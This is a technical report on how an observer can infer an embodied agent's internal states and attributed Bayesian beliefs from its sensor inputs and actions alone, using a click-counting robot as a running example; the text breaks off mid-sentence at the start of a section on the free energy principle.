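# Identifying an embodied agent's internal representations from its behaviour alone

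## The question, and what the observer starts from

An embodied agent senses its surroundings and acts on them in a closed loop, so its actions affect what it senses next. Animals and robots are the usual examples, and a thermostat is a minimal one. People who study such agents often want to know what an agent represents, meaning what it takes to be true of a world it can access only through its sensors. This report covers the problem of finding this out when they cannot inspect the agent's internals and have only its sensor readings and actions. Researchers in artificial life, robotics, decision theory and machine learning have all worked on versions of this problem.

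Suppose a small robot has a microphone on each side, and its only internal state is a counter, n, which starts at 0. A click from the right adds 1 to n, and a click from the left subtracts 1. The robot turns right whenever n is above 0 and otherwise turns left. The counter comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which analyses a device that keeps only the difference between the numbers of two kinds of input. The turning rule is added here.

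Someone who sees the robot turn right after a run of right clicks, and is asked what it believes, will probably say it believes the source of the clicks is on the right. That answer conflates three questions.

One question is which states the robot has. An observer who sees only clicks and turns does not see n, and a robot that kept a separate tally for each side and compared the two would turn at exactly the same moments. A second question is what the states mean. Even an observer who knew that n stood at 1 could read it as a belief about where the source is, a guess about the next click, or just a record that right clicks lead by one. The third question is whether anything inside the robot carries that meaning. Philosophers call the physical state or structure that carries a representation its vehicle. In this robot the counter is the obvious candidate, but a different robot could produce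 the same behaviour by storing a recording of every click and counting them afresh each time it had to turn. Nothing in that robot would hold the value n between turns.

### The sensorimotor loop

To get further, the observer needs a description of sensing and acting that does not already contain beliefs. The standard one is the sensorimotor loop, which *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out in discrete time steps. At each step, the agent is in state x and the environment is in state y. The agent takes an action a, the environment changes and returns a sensor value s, and the agent's state then changes in response.

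They model the agent as a Moore machine. This is a set of states with two rules: a readout r, which gives the action for each state, and an update u, which gives the next state from the present state and the sensor value. In the robot the states are the whole numbers, positive and negative. The readout is "right if n is above 0, otherwise left", and the update is "add 1 for a right click, subtract 1 for a left click". The environment is a Mealy machine, which has a set of states and only one rule, e. That rule takes the environment's state and the agent's action and returns the environment's next state together with a sensor value. Written out, one turn of the loop is

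(y′, s) = e(y, r(x)), and then x′ = u(x, s).

Suppose the counter n is 0 and a loudspeaker is to the robot's right. The readout for 0 is "left", so the robot turns left. The loudspeaker is still on its right, and clicks. The counter goes to 1, and on the next step the robot turns right. The environment's state y has to include which way the robot faces, because the side a click comes from depends on it.

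The two kinds of machine differ in timing. A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, so it acts before the new sensor value arrives, while a Mealy machine can react to its input within the same step. The choice matters little, since Virgo and colleagues point out that the two types could be swapped with small changes to the rest of the setup. In *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015) run much the same cycle for a simulated organism with a one-bit sensor and a one-bit motor on a ring of 16 cells. They remark that there is nothing "agentive" in the equations, which describe any two coupled systems. The observer has to add any claims about belief separately.

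### What it means for a belief to update

For many of the authors in this field a belief is a probability for each way the hidden part of the world might be, and a believer is something whose probabilities change properly when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule fixes what "properly" means. For a hypothesis h and a new sensor value s,

p(h | s) = p(h) p(s | h) / p(s).

The left side is the probability of h after the evidence. The right side is the probability of h before the evidence, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if h were true, and divided by how likely the evidence was overall.

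The attributed model is the environment that the observer describes the agent as believing in. Suppose that for the robot this is a simple world with one source, which stays either on the left or on the right. Each click comes from the source's side with probability 3/4 and from the other side, as an echo might, with probability 1/4. Before any clicks, the source is equally likely to be on either side. Then a right click arrives. The probability that the source is on the right and the click comes from the right is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The probability that the source is on the left and the click comes from the right is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. A right click therefore had probability 3/8 + 1/8 = 1/2, and the probability that the source is on the right is now 3/8 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4.

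Meanwhile n has gone from 0 to 1. A left click next would return the probability to 1/2 and the counter to 0. So the observer can pair the state 0 with the belief "1/2" and the state 1 with the belief "3/4", and the pairing continues to hold as clicks come in. A function that assigns beliefs to states in this way is called a belief map, written ψ. The robot itself only adds and subtracts 1, without multiplying or dividing.

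The 3/4 comes from the observer, who chose the attributed model. If the observer had assumed that nine clicks in ten come from the source's own side, the same click would have raised the probability to 9/10, and the same counter would have fitted just as well. The observer also assumes that the source stays on one side, which is false in a real room because a loudspeaker changes sides as the robot turns. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor deliberately allow for false assumptions like this. Their definition requires an interpretation to fit the machine's own dynamics and the inputs it receives, but not the world outside, so the beliefs attributed to an agent can be consistent and wrong.

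### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing things the intentional stance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as a strategy of treating a system as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, which is the easiest way to predict and explain what some systems do. The paper also warns that people readily see agency and intention in minimal non-human stimuli if the movement has the right cues, so an attribution can reflect the observer's habits more than the system's capabilities. The robot's apparent search for the source is therefore weak evidence about the robot.

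The as-if approach is a research programme that aims to make the intentional stance precise enough to check. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a theorist who picks a formal theory of rational action and supplies it with some beliefs and a goal. If the system's physical behaviour roughly matches what the theory recommends, the system is an as-if agent relative to that theory, those beliefs and that goal. The same system may match under several quite different choices, and McGregor and colleagues count this as a strength.

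The as-if approach also avoids an old dispute over whether thermostats are agents. Some textbooks classify simple feedback devices, such as thermostats and guided torpedoes, as agents. Fred Dretske, Hans Jonas and others hold that a thermostat may behave in some ways as if it were an agent without being one. An as-if theorist need not decide, because even a sceptic can want to know in what sense a thermostat behaves *as though* it were an agent. The theorist can also leave open whether attributed beliefs are ever real states of the system.

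McGregor and colleagues contrast this kind of description with a mechanistic one, in which the theorist posits internal states and workings that would produce the behaviour. They insist that the two descriptions explain the same behaviour of the same system and do not compete. For example, "the robot thinks the source is on the right and wants to face it" and "the robot's counter is above 0" can both be good explanations of the same turn.

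### Describing behaviour and describing mechanism

Roboticists learned the same distinction by making mistakes. They gave the name "frame-of-reference problem" to how easily an observer's description of what a robot does is confused with a description of what goes on inside it. In *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, Clancey (1989) asks whether the representations in any such description belong to the robot, its designer or the observer. One of his examples is AARON, Harold Cohen's program that draws people standing in gardens. A viewer sees depth in the drawings, but the program keeps no mental photograph of the picture and applies simple two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough space, so the depth belongs to the viewer's description. Clancey suggests that most existing cognitive models are descriptions relative to an observer, which their creators had mistaken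 for mechanisms inside the agent.

The classic illustration is Herbert Simon's ant. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon watches an ant make its way home across a beach, climbing a small dune at an angle and going round a pebble. He sketches its path and imagines showing the unlabelled sketch to a friend, who might take it for the track of a skier, a boat beating upwind among shoals, or a student's search for a proof in geometry. The path is irregular and hard to describe, but Simon hypothesises that its complexity comes mostly from the beach, and that an ant with a few simple habits would leave the same track.

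Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, write one such habit as a rule: if the obstacle sensor on the left fires, turn right, and vice versa. With the same rule, an ant 100 times larger walks more or less straight home, because its sensors no longer pick up the pebbles. So neither the rule nor the beach explains the path on its own. They also mention the opposite case, moving a hand in a straight line, which looks simple but takes complicated processing.

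The robots Pfeifer and Scheier discuss make the point harder to dismiss, because their builders know what the mechanism contains. A group of small robots called Didabots, released among scattered polystyrene cubes, pushes most of the cubes into a few clusters or against the wall within about 20 minutes. The robots appear to be tidying, but each has a simple neural network that turns it away from whichever side is stimulated, and no representation of cubes, pushing or clusters. Another of these machines has no electronics, yet it walks down a shallow slope with a strikingly human gait.

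In the loop, the agent's rules and the environment's rule together produce the path, so Simon's friend, who has only the path, cannot tell what each contributed. An observer who also has the sensor values can learn much more. If they see that each swerve to the right followed a signal on the left, they can write down the ant's rule. But the rule describes only how the ant responds, and many different arrangements of neurons could respond that way. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) uses this to object to defining agency by behaviour at all. If outward behaviour is the only evidence for agency, it ends up as the definition of agency, although it can easily mislead about what happens inside. The objection counts against anyone who infers mechanism from behaviour. The as-if theorist can accept it, but must then claim less.

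### What the observer has to fix first

An observer must make several decisions to write down the loop, and the beliefs the observer later attributes to the agent depend on those decisions.

The observer must first decide where the agent ends and its environment begins. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent (2025)* argues that any attribution of agency depends on a set of prior commitments, which it calls a reference frame, and that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. Suppose a fault makes one of the robot's microphones register every third left click as a right click. The robot miscounts if the boundary encloses its whole body, but if the boundary encloses only the counter, the microphones are part of the environment and the counter is accurately counting misleading signals. Observing the robot can't settle which description is right. The placement of parts also matters as much as their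 function. When the designers of the Didabots moved the sensors to the front, the robots mostly avoided the cubes.

Next the observer lists the possible sensor values and actions. If the sensor values are only "left click" and "right click", the list leaves out loudness, and a robot that responds consistently to loudness will look erratic. The choice of variables can even determine whether the system counts as an agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* notes that some systems qualify under one plausible set of causal variables but not under another.

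The time step is a smaller decision, but it affects how many sensor values the observer has to list. If each click counts as one step, two values are enough for the robot. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, most steps contain no click, and the list needs a third value, "silence", which leaves n unchanged.

Finally, the methods differ greatly in what they assume the observer knows about the environment and the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of machine-learning techniques for working out what an agent is rewarded for, usually assumes that the observer knows the environment but not the goal. The classical theorems of decision theory, which show that preferences meeting certain consistency conditions can be represented as maximising expected utility, assume that the theorist already knows the preferences. McGregor and colleagues assume neither a known environment nor known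 preferences, and do not consider the true environment at all.

Some analyses start instead with a goal the observer chooses. For a thermostat, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues suggest keeping the room between 19 °C and 25 °C. They state that this goal is not a physical property of the device. It may come from a designer's specification or, for an organism, a biologist's hypothesis about its evolution. Their version of the good regulator theorem, the claim that whatever controls a system well must have a model of it, takes the chosen goal as given.

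### How much behaviour the observer has

"Behaviour" can mean anything from a log of one afternoon to a complete rule for how the agent acts, and results that hold for one need not hold for the other. Suppose a second robot is identical to the first except that its counter cannot go above 10. After eleven right clicks, n is 11 in the first robot and 10 in the second. After ten left clicks, n is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, and the robots turn in different directions for the first time.

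An observer with one recorded run may well never see this. The log contains only the histories that occurred and the action that followed each. If the agent acts partly at random, the log does not give the action probabilities even for those histories, since each appears with a single outcome.

With many runs from the same starting point, the observer can estimate probabilities and will see more histories, but the loop between the robot's actions and its inputs still limits which histories occur. In its own room the robot's movements help determine which clicks it hears. If its turns keep swinging the source from one side to the other, right clicks may never outnumber left clicks by eleven. An experimenter can break the loop by supplying the inputs directly. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley imagine one who, like Descartes' malicious demon, feeds the agent whatever series of sensor values she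 likes. For the robot, she could use headphones. Twenty-one well-chosen clicks would reveal that the counter sticks, but only if the experimenter thought to try them, and no ordinary series of trials would reveal a counter that stuck at a million.

The strongest form of access to an agent's behaviour is knowing its policy, which is how it would act after any possible history, including those nobody has tried. McGregor, timorl and Virgo assume that the theorist knows how the system would behave for any input sequences over any number of trials or, according to a footnote, at least has a model of this. Most theorems about attributed beliefs make the same assumption, so they set an upper limit on what a real observer with finite data could learn.

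Some analyses assume more than the agent's behaviour. Both of those by Virgo and his co-authors assume that the machine's states and update rule are known. An observer who cannot see inside the machine must first construct a set of states from the policy before assigning beliefs to them.

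## Working out which internal states the behaviour requires

An observer who knows an agent's policy but cannot see inside the agent can learn something about its internal states by comparing histories, the sequences of sensor values it might have received so far. If two histories lead to different actions, either immediately or after the same further inputs, something inside the agent must have differed at the end of those histories, because its inputs were identical from then on. If the agent acts the same after both histories whatever inputs follow, the observer has no behavioural reason to assign them different internal states.

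The click-counting robot turns right both after one right click (net count 1) and after two (net count 2). If a left click follows, the counts become 0 and 1, and the robot turns left in the first case and right in the second. The same method separates any two counts. If the lower count is positive, the observer adds that many left clicks, and if it is negative, that many right clicks. This brings the lower count to 0 and leaves the higher one above 0, so the behaviour requires a separate state for each count. But "right, left" and "left, right" both give 0, and no further clicks will separate them.

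### Moore's experiments and the smallest machine

Edward Moore set out this kind of reasoning in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He imagined someone choosing a sealed machine's inputs and watching its outputs to find out which machine it is or what state it is in. Two machines are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every sequence of inputs, so no experiment of this kind can tell them apart.

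Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, also treated automata as "black boxes". They simplified the machines by dropping the output function, so each one answers only yes or no. The click robot fits this format if "yes" means a right turn and "no" means a left turn.

John Myhill and Anil Nerode gave the standard way of building a machine from behaviour alone. Let g and g′ be two histories, and let gc be g followed by a further sequence of sensor values c. The histories are equivalent if

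action after gc = action after g′c, for every c, including the empty sequence.

The observer groups equivalent histories into classes and makes each class a state. The readout for a state is the action the agent takes after any history in the class. To find the update, the observer takes any history in the class, adds the new sensor value and looks up which class the longer history belongs to. Every history in the class gives the same result, because if g and g′ are equivalent, they stay equivalent when the same sensor value is added to both. The new value and whatever follows it together form a continuation of g and g′, and equivalent histories lead to the same actions under every continuation.

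No machine with the same behaviour can have fewer states than the constructed machine. In any such machine, leaving aside states it can never reach, all the histories that lead to a given state must be equivalent, because what the machine does next depends only on that state. Each state therefore belongs to a single class, and there must be at least one state for every class. If no two states behave identically, there is exactly one per class, and the machine differs from the constructed one only in the names of its states. The smallest machine is therefore unique up to renaming, so the complete policy identifies it.

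By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can produce the behaviour exactly when there are finitely many classes. The click robot has one class for every whole number, so no machine with finite memory can follow its policy forever. In any real robot built to this design, the counter would stop increasing at some maximum.

### A robot that stores every click

The robot that stores every click and recounts the whole list each time it has to turn could be holding any of 1,024 lists after ten clicks, while the other robot's counter could have only 11 values. Yet the construction gives the same machine for both, because they act identically after every history.

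An observer who recovers the counts has therefore shown that the robot's stored state must differ whenever the count differs, not that the robot contains a counter. The list-storing robot meets this requirement, but it also stores many distinctions that never affect what it does, such as the order of the clicks.

An observer who timed the robots might notice that the list-storing robot gets slower as its list grows. A description in discrete time steps leaves this delay out. If the observer recorded response times as well as actions, the robots would no longer be equivalent.

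### The least a robot has to remember

Robotics has its own version of this theory. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) ask how little a robot's internal system can retain and still do its job. They begin with a robot much like the list-storing one, whose internal state is the full sequence of its actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so they look for ways to group histories under shared labels.

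Sakcak and colleagues call a labelling sufficient if the present label, the action and the next observation always determine the next label. Only then can the robot discard the history and keep just the label. Labelling the click robot's histories by which way it turns is not sufficient, because counts of 1 and 2 both get the label "right", but after a left click the next label should be "left" for one and "right" for the other. They show that grouping complete histories by label produces a deterministic machine if and only if the labelling is sufficient.

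The remedy is to split the labels only until they are sufficient. After a left click, the robot turns left if its count was 1 but still turns right if its count was higher, so 1 needs its own label. After a right click, it turns right if its count was 0 but still turns left if its count was lower, so 0 needs its own label too. The next round separates 2 and −1 for the same reason, and the process continues until every count has its own label. Sakcak and colleagues call the result a minimal sufficient refinement. They cite an earlier theorem that this refinement is unique up to relabelling for a deterministic system. The system need not be finite, so the theorem covers the click robot.

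Sufficiency alone doesn't require the robot to distinguish any histories, because giving them all the same label is also sufficient. What the robot must distinguish depends on the labelling that the observer starts with. Starting with the robot's actions gives the states that this robot's behaviour requires. An engineer would more likely start with whether some task has succeeded, which gives the least that any robot would need for the task. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) describes the same standard, under which removing anything from a minimal sufficient system makes the tasks unsolvable. A particular robot may keep track of more than its task needs, so the engineer's answer and the observer's can differ.

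### Agents that act partly at random

An agent that acts partly at random may do different things after the same history, so the observer has to compare probabilities instead of single actions. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, work out how to do this for any device that turns a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. With sensor values as the inputs and actions as the outputs, two pasts are equivalent if

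p(future actions | future sensor values, past) = p(future actions | future sensor values, past′)

for all future sensor values. They call the resulting classes causal states. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the device's ε-transducer.

A past now has to include the agent's actions as well as its sensor values. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's example systems alternates between copying its input bit and inverting it. An observer can't tell which step it has reached from the inputs alone or the outputs alone, but a single output that matches its input shows that the system has just copied and will invert next.

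Barnett and Crutchfield prove that causal states, which are groups of pasts, predict future outputs as well as the entire past does. They also prove that no equally predictive grouping stores less information, and that any grouping that predicts as well and stores as little is identical to the causal states, except for pasts with probability zero. These results assume that the statistics do not change over time and that outputs never depend on later inputs.

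This framework uses pasts that stretch back forever, so it does not fit the click robot, because an endless series of clicks need not have a definite net count. McGregor and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only future behaviour. They represent an agent by a transducer that gives probabilities for its next action. After each action and sensor value, the transducer becomes another transducer, which describes the behaviour from then on. At a count of 2, the click robot's transducer is the policy "turn right unless left clicks from now on outnumber right clicks by two or more".

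Randomness can also make the recovered states differ from the mechanism's own. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a device with two internal states, A and B. In A, it copies its input bit and then stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability. In B, it either copies and stays in B or inverts and moves to A, again with equal probability. An inversion shows that the device is now in A, but after a copy the observer cannot be sure. If the device has made k copies since its last inversion, Bayes' rule gives a probability of k/(k+1) that it is in B. The probability that the next output is an inversion is half of that, k/(2(k+1)), which is 0 for k = 0, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, never repeating. Each value of k is therefore a separate causal state, so the ε-transducer has infinitely many states although the device has two.

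The uniqueness theorem still holds, because it compares only ways of sorting past inputs and outputs, and these often don't reveal whether this device is in A or B. For a deterministic agent, the recovered states are distinctions that any mechanism producing the behaviour must keep. But when hidden chance events change the agent's state, they are the distinctions an observer needs to predict the agent, and the mechanism may have fewer states.

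### What a finite experiment can miss

When the observer has only a record instead of the whole policy, more than one smallest machine may fit it. Suppose the log for the click robot shows that it turned left at the start, right after a right click, and left again after a left click. A machine with two states, "turning left" and "turning right", fits this log. But the log contains no left click while the robot was turning left, and no right click while it was turning right. Either state could follow in each case, so four different two-state machines fit. One of them turns towards the latest click, and none is the counter. Two right clicks and then a left click would have ruled out the machine that follows the latest click, because the real robot would still have been turning right.

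Longer logs help, but Moore proved they never remove the problem completely. For any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine with different behaviour would have given the same results. For the click robot, a counter that sticks just above the highest count in the log will always fit.

States can also be hard to tell apart even when the robot visits them often. Counts of 10 and 11 lead to the same turns on every continuation shorter than ten clicks. Of the 1,024 continuations of exactly ten clicks, only one, ten left clicks in a row, separates them. An experimenter who chose clicks at random would probably miss it.

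Knowing an upper limit on the number of states makes the task much easier. Moore showed that in a machine with n states, n − 1 inputs are enough to separate any two states that differ in behaviour. A robot whose counter could not go past 10 or −10 would have 21 states, so an experimenter who knew this would never need more than 20 clicks to separate a pair. If the machine can also get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify it up to behavioural equivalence. However, no finite experiment can establish the limit, so the experimenter has to get it from other information, such as the size of the robot's memory.

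Experiments also change the agent. For example, a robot might be primed to jump at a left click, primed to jump at a right click, or unprimed, with any click cancelling the priming. The experimenter sounds a left click and the robot stays still. It was either unprimed or primed for a right click, but it is now unprimed either way, so no further test can reveal which. Moore proved that there are machines like this, in which any two states can be told apart by some experiment but no single experiment is sure to reveal the starting state. With two identical copies of the robot, the experimenter could find the starting state by trying a different click on each.

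Often the observer doesn't choose the inputs. In Barnett and Crutchfield's measure, the amount of information a device's causal states store depends on the inputs it receives. A device that has to keep only the previous input bit stores 1 bit of information when its inputs are fair coin tosses, but none when they are all 1s, because it then stays in one state. Barnett and Crutchfield also give a case in which infinitely many devices would turn the same random input into the same random output. An observer who watches an animal only in its usual surroundings faces the same difficulty.

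For agents that act at random, there is sampling error as well. In the device with states A and B, the chance of an inversion is 5/12 after five copies and 3/7 after six, a difference of about 0.012. Using only the next output, an observer would need more than ten thousand examples of each to tell the two cases apart with reasonable confidence. An observer with less data is likely to merge the two states, so the number of states found depends partly on how long the observer has been watching.

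### Comparing a trained model with a known machine

Sometimes the observer already has a state machine and wants to know whether another system behaves as if it had the same states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes a test for generative models, which are trained programs that produce sequences one step at a time. The test requires the true structure of the domain to be a known finite automaton. For any two of the automaton's states, the paper defines a Myhill–Nerode boundary, the set of minimal continuations that the automaton accepts from one state but not from the other.

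The click robot has infinitely many states, but it can still illustrate a boundary. Let "accept" mean "end by turning right", and compare a count of 2 with a count of 1. A single left click belongs to the boundary between them because the robot then ends by turning right only if the count was 2. A right click followed by two left clicks belongs to it for the same reason.

A model's boundary between two sequences is likewise the set of continuations it accepts after one but not after the other. Boundary recall is the share of the true boundary that is also in the model's boundary, and boundary precision is the share of the model's boundary that is correct. The compression test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same state. The model's boundary between them should be empty, so a model of the click robot would fail if it predicted different turns after "right, left" and "left, right".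 The distinction test uses pairs that lead to different states and measures how much of the true boundary the model recovers.

These measures ignore the continuations on which two states agree. This is useful because two states, such as counts of 10 and 11, may agree on nearly all continuations, so a model that failed to distinguish them would still get almost every randomly chosen one right. But a model that passed both tests could store its states in any form, including as a full list of its inputs. The tests also require a correct automaton for comparison, which an observer studying an unfamiliar animal or robot does not have.

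### States without meanings

An observer can use the recovered machine to rule out some explanations. For example, the click robot cannot be responding only to the latest click, whatever it has inside it. But the observer cannot tell from the machine what any of its states represents.

A device can keep a light on whenever someone is in a room by using a door sensor that adds 1 to a total when a person enters and subtracts 1 when a person leaves. The light is on whenever the total is above 0. This is the same machine as the robot, with "enters" in place of "right click" and "light on" in place of "turn right". A count of 2 seems to mean that two people are in the room, but in the robot the same state seems to be evidence about where a sound is coming from. Nothing in the states, the readout or the update favours either meaning. Sakcak and colleagues relate their framework to enactivism, a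 view of cognition in which the structures a brain needs arise from sensing and acting and need not have meaningful parts fixed in advance. To say what the robot believes, an observer has to add an attributed model and a belief map to the recovered states.

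## Assigning beliefs to states so that they update by Bayes' rule

An observer who has recovered a machine's states can choose an attributed model and a belief map, but most choices violate Bayes' rule as soon as the machine changes state. Suppose the observer reads a count of 1 as 75% confidence that the source is on the right. Bayes' rule and the attributed model then determine how confident the robot should be after the next click, and the belief map must assign exactly that confidence to the next count. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo and colleagues express this requirement as an equation that an observer can check one transition at a time.

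### The consistency equation

Let h be a hidden state of the attributed model, such as "the source is on the right". The model supplies φ(s | h), the probability of sensor value s if h is true. The belief map supplies ψ(h | x), the probability that the observer attributes to the agent for h when the agent is in state x. Together they give an attributed probability for the next sensor value:

ψ(s | x) = Σ_h ψ(h | x) φ(s | h).

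The interpretation is consistent if

ψ(h | x) φ(s | h) = ψ(s | x) ψ(h | x′)

for every h, whenever the agent can go from x to x′ on receiving s. This is Bayes' rule multiplied out, with the belief assigned to the new state standing where the posterior would be.

Suppose the robot is at a count of 1 and each click comes from the source's side with probability 3/4. After a right click, the left side of the equation for "right" is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Before the click, the attributed probability of a right click was 9/16 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 10/16. The observer must therefore read a count of 2 as (9/16) / (10/16) = 9/10 confidence in "right".

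A second version covers worlds that change. The model now supplies κ(h′, s | h), the probability that a world in state h produces s and moves to h′, and the equation becomes

Σ_h ψ(h | x) κ(h′, s | h) = ψ(s | x) ψ(h′ | x′).

Virgo and colleagues call this filtering, or inference when the hidden state is fixed. They prove that if a deterministic machine passes the one-step check, the belief assigned to it after any sequence of inputs is the one Bayes' rule would give for the whole sequence.

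The equation does exclude some interpretations of the robot. Suppose the observer attributes to it a model in which the source swaps sides with probability 1/10 after each click. If the probability of "right" starts at 1/2, a right click raises it to 3/4, and the possible swap lowers it to 0.70. A left click and another possible swap then lower it to 0.45. But the count is back at 0, which already stands for 0.50, so the observer can't interpret the counter as tracking a source that swaps sides with this probability.

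### One counter, many belief maps

Many readings remain. Let p be the probability that a click comes from the source's side, and let o be the prior odds that the source is on the right. A right click multiplies the odds by p/(1−p) and a left click divides them by the same number, so the order of the clicks makes no difference and the attributed odds at count n are

o × (p/(1−p))ⁿ.

Every p strictly between 0 and 1, with any positive o, gives a consistent interpretation. With o = 1 and p = 0.6, a count of 1 means only 60% confidence, against the 75% and 90% found earlier for p = 0.75 and p = 0.9. If p = 0.5, clicks carry no information about the source and the belief never changes. Below 0.5 the direction reverses, because clicks now tend to come from the side opposite the source, and a high count stands for confidence that the source is on the left. Virgo and colleagues use p = 0.75, for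 which the odds with o = 1 are 3ⁿ. (The formula printed in their appendix contains a slip, since its two probabilities add up to 1/2.)

The counter's states can be assigned beliefs that update by Bayes' rule only if clicks carry no information or a right click is as likely when the source is on the right as a left click is when the source is on the left. Suppose instead that a right click has probability 3/4 when the source is on the right and 1/2 when it is on the left. A right click then multiplies the odds that the source is on the right by 3/2, and a left click halves them. After one of each, the count is back where it started but the odds are 3/4 of what they were, so the same count would need two different beliefs.

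The formula also requires a counter with no limit. If the counter stops at 10, another right click leaves the count unchanged, although Bayes' rule requires the odds to rise. Within this family, the only p strictly between 0 and 1 that still satisfies the equation is 0.5. For p = 0.75, the confidence at a count of 10 is already above 99.99%, so the discrepancy at that step is tiny, but the equation must hold exactly.

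### Interpreting a machine reconstructed from behaviour

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer knows the machine's states and update rule, which they call "admittedly a strong assumption". Without that knowledge, an observer can apply the equation only to the machine reconstructed from behaviour.

For a deterministic agent, an interpretation of the smallest machine with the same behaviour also fits the real mechanism. Each state the mechanism can reach has a counterpart in the smallest machine, so the observer can give it the counterpart's belief, and the updates still match. Virgo and colleagues show this for a machine that keeps a separate tally of each kind of input. The counter's interpretation also fits this machine because the difference between its tallies changes just as the count does.

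The two-tally machine can also be interpreted as estimating the bias of a coin, but the simple counter cannot. If both tallies start at 1 and all biases are equally likely at first, the attributed probability that the next click will be a right click is the right tally divided by the sum of the two. After one click of each kind, another right click raises this probability from 1/2 to 3/5. After ten of each, it raises the probability only to 12/23, or about 52%. The simple counter goes from 0 to 1 in both cases, so its state cannot distinguish these two probabilities.

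If the click robot turned by comparing two tallies, its mechanism could be interpreted as learning how reliable its evidence is. An observer working from the smallest machine that produces the same behaviour would never find that interpretation. So although behaviour alone is compatible with too many interpretations, an observer who relies on it can also miss some that the mechanism allows.

### Which transitions are possible

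A machine may change state at random, so the full equation multiplies each side by the probability of moving from x to x′ on receiving s. This probability cancels if it is positive, and if it is zero, both sides are zero and the equation imposes no constraint. Consistency therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

Suppose a finite machine is so noisy that any state can follow any other under every input. The belief attributed to any state x must give at least one input positive probability. After that input the machine could be in any state, but Bayes' rule allows only one posterior. Every state must therefore carry that posterior, so the only consistent interpretation is the trivial one in which the belief never changes.

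This result applies to the two-state copying device described earlier, since the device can go from A or B to either state whichever bit arrives. It also applies to a click robot with 21 possible counts and a one-in-a-million chance, at each click, of jumping to a random count. That robot would behave almost exactly like one without the fault. Real machines always have some noise, so exact consistency is in this respect a poor guide to them.

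### Inputs the agent is taken to rule out

Virgo and colleagues call an input subjectively impossible if the belief assigned to the agent's present state gives that input probability zero. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so it specifies no posterior, and their definition allows any. They compare this to logic, where any proposition follows from a contradiction. As a result, the equation can allow interpretations an observer might not expect.

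Setting p = 1 in the click robot shows the effect. With o = 1, the attributed belief is 1/2 at a count of 0, certain of "right" at every positive count and certain of "left" at every negative count. At a count of 1, a left click has probability 0 under the attributed belief. If one arrives anyway, the count returns to 0 and the belief returns to 1/2, which the definition permits. Even the counter that stops at 10 satisfies the definition, because another right click leaves the belief certain of "right".

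Virgo and colleagues give the example of a machine with one undecided state and two certain ones, which moves at random when an input contradicts its certainty. This machine also counts as consistent. They suggest leaving some states without an interpretation, or adding conditions that would make beliefs meaningful after such an input. Without such a rule, an observer can account for a machine's odd transitions by attributing to it a model in which the inputs that cause them never occur. Checking which inputs the agent actually receives would show whether those inputs occur, but the definition doesn't require this.

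### Adding actions and a goal

So far, the robot's turns have not affected how its counts are interpreted. Biehl and Virgo include them by using a standard problem from decision theory, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP consists of a world with hidden states, a set of actions, a rule κ(h′, s | h, a) for how the world responds to each action, and a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action. The problem is to choose actions that maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The solution is an optimal policy π*, which gives an action for each belief.

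An agent qualifies as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its attributed beliefs must update correctly when the model takes its actions into account:

ψ(h′ | x′) = Σ_h κ(h′, s | h, r(x)) ψ(h | x) / ψ(s | x),

for any input with positive attributed probability. And its action must be optimal for the belief it is in:

r(x) = π*(ψ(x)).

The reward, like the hidden states, is part of the interpretation, so the agent never has to receive it. To show that such agents exist, Biehl and Virgo build a machine from Edward Sondik's 1978 solution to a two-state problem. They interpret the machine's state, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability of the first hidden state. The machine switches its action when that number passes 0.1188.

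The second condition rules out many readings of the click robot. Suppose the observer attributes a reward of 1 for turning towards the source's side and 0 for turning away, in a world where turns affect neither the source nor the clicks. The optimal action is to turn towards the more probable side. The robot turns left at a count of 0, so the odds of "right" there must be at most 1. It turns right at a count of 1, so the odds there must be at least 1. With p = 0.75, this limits o to between 1/3 and 1, whereas the updating condition allowed any positive value. This reward also rules out every p below 0.5. The observer could allow such values by rewarding turns away from the source instead, so the beliefs that fit the robot's behaviour depend on the goal the observer attributes to it.

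Requiring a POMDP interpretation also rules out trivial interpretations for any agent that takes more than one action. The policy assigns one action to each belief, so an agent with a constant belief would always act the same way. This strengthens the result about noisy machines. The 21-count robot with its one-in-a-million fault can only have constant beliefs, but it still turns both ways, so no POMDP interpretation fits it.

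Optimality here is relative to the attributed model, so the same policy may do badly in a real room, where the robot's turns affect which side the source is on. The first condition alone is even looser, since a machine with no outputs can satisfy it under a model in which its states influence the world. Biehl and Virgo note that such "actions" exist only in the interpretation. They say they chose exact updating and exact optimality for precision, and do not claim that either is realistic for living organisms.

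### The free energy principle

One way to relax exact updating is to measure how far the agent's beliefs fall short of it. For a belief q(h) and a model p, the free energy after sensor value s is

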